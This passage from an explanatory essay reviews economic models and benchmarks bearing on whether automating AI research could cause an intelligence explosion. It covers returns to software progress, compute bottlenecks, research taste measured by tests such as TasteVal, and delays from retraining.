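*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent review whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. It estimates that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, a leading company could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. It cites Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of r for three areas of AI, which have central values from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling every 4.5 months,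 progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

Chan and colleagues leave compute out of that calculation, which amounts to setting labour's share at 1. With the same λ and β, labour's share has to exceed 0.72 for progress to accelerate. At Greenblatt's share of 0.6, each doubling would take about an eighth longer than the last. The uncertainty in r is also large, and in two of the three areas the 90% interval extends well below 1.

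### Whether labour can replace experiments

The formula for research input assumes that more labour always helps, however scarce compute becomes. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) drops that assumption and uses the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use σ% more compute per researcher.

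| How labour and compute combine | Condition for an explosion on fixed hardware |
|---|---|
| **Labour replaces compute easily (σ above 1)** | r above 1 |
| **The formula above (σ equal to 1)** | a × r above 1 |
| **Labour can't make up for missing compute (σ below 1)** | Improvements get easier to find as software improves |

The last condition is unlikely to hold, since ideas usually get harder to find. If it did hold, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI.

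To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on pay, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies used far more of it per employee. Using raw compute, they estimated a σ of 2.58, which implies that labour easily replaces compute. But companies may have needed more compute per researcher because a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest model. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments does not increase research output.

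The data aren't sufficient to determine which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went to research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which is a serious problem for estimating how companies respond to the price of those experiments.

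Forethought responds to the compute objection by arguing that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. This holds for experiments of a fixed size, but if a company uses the same improvement to make its newest model more powerful, near-frontier experiments also require more powerful models, and the company can run no more of them than before. The response therefore works only if small experiments are good predictors of how large models behave. There is some evidence that they are, as OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

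Ho and Whitfill have called for experiments to replace this kind of inference. A laboratory could randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and track how much they discover, which would measure a directly. It could also check how often methods that succeed in small runs succeed in large ones. Their own calculations show why such evidence is needed. Chan and colleagues cite their estimates based on counts of published work, but Ho and Whitfill also made one from OpenAI's staff and compute spending from 2022 to 2025. With labour's share at a third, a × r was only about 0.3.

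### Lambert's objections

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks these models misdescribe research. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a response to the *AI 2027* scenario, he argues that progress rests on data work, which is messy and depends on intuition. People look through examples and start expensive training runs on a hunch. His team once found that a small set of synthetic instruction examples also improved a model's mathematics. He calls this a lucky find that a program could not have reached by steadily improving a score. He expects AI to be good at raising narrow scores, but not at having the kind of idea that led to GPT-3. He also doubts that companies short of compute would give billions of dollars' worth of it to automated researchers.

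Lambert predicted in 2025 that there would be no obvious acceleration for a few years. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026 counts against that prediction. Anthropic also reported, in a figure cited by Chan and colleagues, that the share of its research and development work completed by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Lambert's objection to fully autonomous research has not been refuted, because nobody has yet done AI research without people.

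Greenblatt answered in the comments that *AI 2027* attributes the largest speedups to later AI that is better than people at the whole research job, including the messy parts, rather than to coding. It puts the gain from automating all coding at 5x, while Greenblatt himself expected about 3x. *AI 2027* estimates that people working without AI would take about five years to get from the perfect coder to the perfect researcher, and assumes that AI would shorten this. So Lambert actually disagrees with the forecast about how hard it is to automate judgement.

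### Research taste in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project built its forecasts around that judgement. In its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), research taste also includes learning from the results of experiments. The project estimates that top researchers' taste is about four times the median, so a median researcher would need about four times as much experimental compute to make the same progress.

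Better taste relieves the shortage of compute. A team with twice the taste gets as much from its processors as an equally staffed team with twice as many. If each doubling of software multiplies AI's taste by 2^τ, the condition for acceleration becomes:

(a + (1 − a) × τ) × r > 1

With Greenblatt's inputs and a labour share of 0.6, a τ of 0.17 is enough for the loop to accelerate, which means taste would have to improve by 12% each time software doubled. At a labour share of 0.5, taste would have to improve by about 40% per doubling.

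The project's fastest scenarios involve a *taste-only singularity*, in which better taste makes each doubling of AI's abilities quicker than the last, even without better coding or more compute. When the project published the model in December 2025, it based its assumptions about taste mostly on judgement, because nobody had measured AI's taste separately from its coding ability.

### Tests of AI research taste

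P-Zero Research has since published the full results of the tests that the AI Futures Project cited in August. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The models and experts could only describe experiments and interpret results, while the same separate AI wrote and ran the code for all of them. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics processor, and the standard for each problem was the best human attempt.

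A model had a taste of 2x if it needed half the expert's processor time to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a taste of 2.3x (95% confidence interval 1.15x to 4.37x), while OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had 0.07x. Among the leading models, taste doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

The quality of the final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. The two measures can diverge because progress on a problem usually slows towards the end. An expert may spend the last 20 hours on a small improvement, so a model that is only slightly better can reach the expert's final score in half the time. The faster trend matters for the production function because it measures savings in compute, but it does not mean that AI's discoveries are improving at that pace.

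The test also leaves out much of what Lambert described. Researchers did not have to choose a problem, and scoring was quick and reliable. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the taste of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, but with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The experts did not try this harder version, so they might have done worse too. In the attempts examined closely, people were better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

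None of the 540 AI solutions examined contained a newly invented component. Most combined or adjusted published methods. But the experts didn't invent any components either, so the test can't show whether people are better than AI at inventing them.

Other tests measure more directly how well AI chooses what to work on, and AI does worse on them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with what human researchers in the same four fields went on to do. The AI agents fell well short, mainly because they had trouble turning a promising direction into the concrete approaches that people pursued. A proposal could differ from what people did and still be good, so this comparison measures agreement with researchers more than success. *rTaste* (2026) describes earlier work that did look at success, in which experts rated AI's ideas as more novel than people's, but the advantage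 disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out. It also reports that models asked to judge whether proposals are sound are strongly biased towards approving them.

AI does better when the choice is narrower. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models could learn to predict which of two ideas would score higher on a test, and that they did this about as well as the leading models or better. The experiments covered only language-processing tests.

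When Jaffe and Sherburn put their rate of improvement in taste into the AI Futures model with Daniel Kokotajlo's August settings, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They assumed that the untested parts of taste, including the choice of problems, would improve just as fast. If those parts improve more slowly, the 88% estimate would be too high.

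### How strong the loop is now

All these models describe what happens once AI does all the work of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include METR researchers and academic economists, estimates how close the present feedback loop is to sustaining itself. For it to do so, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of uplift suggest about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though the figure has been rising. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call this calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

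The 9% does not include better research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that including it would push a fully automated laboratory past the threshold under most of the paper's assumptions. But if a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes gains that let the same hardware do more AI research from gains that reduce the share of tasks only people can do. Amdahl's law implies that the first kind helps less and less without the second.

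### Larger runs and retraining time

Estimates of r based on past data are probably too high for a world with fixed hardware. Part of the measured software progress came from companies buying more processors, which made methods such as the transformer more valuable. If half of Greenblatt's 3.5x, measured in logarithms, came about this way, then at a labour share of 0.6, a × r would fall from 0.90 to 0.45 and the threshold would rise from 0.64 to 0.90. Researchers have also been able to look for new methods at each new scale of hardware, but with fixed hardware they would have to keep searching at the same scale.

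Training also takes time, which none of the formulas includes. Large runs can last three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software doubles about every 12 days once progress is ten times as fast as now. At that rate, it would double at least seven times during a three-month run, so each new model would be far out of date before it was finished.

Companies could respond by training for less time. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for making the model more powerful. Companies could also improve an existing model through post-training, or make it cheaper to run, without retraining it from scratch. Forethought expects that, with these workarounds, retraining will delay progress but not block it. Chan and colleagues are less sure and say there is no direct evidence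 of how far such methods can go.
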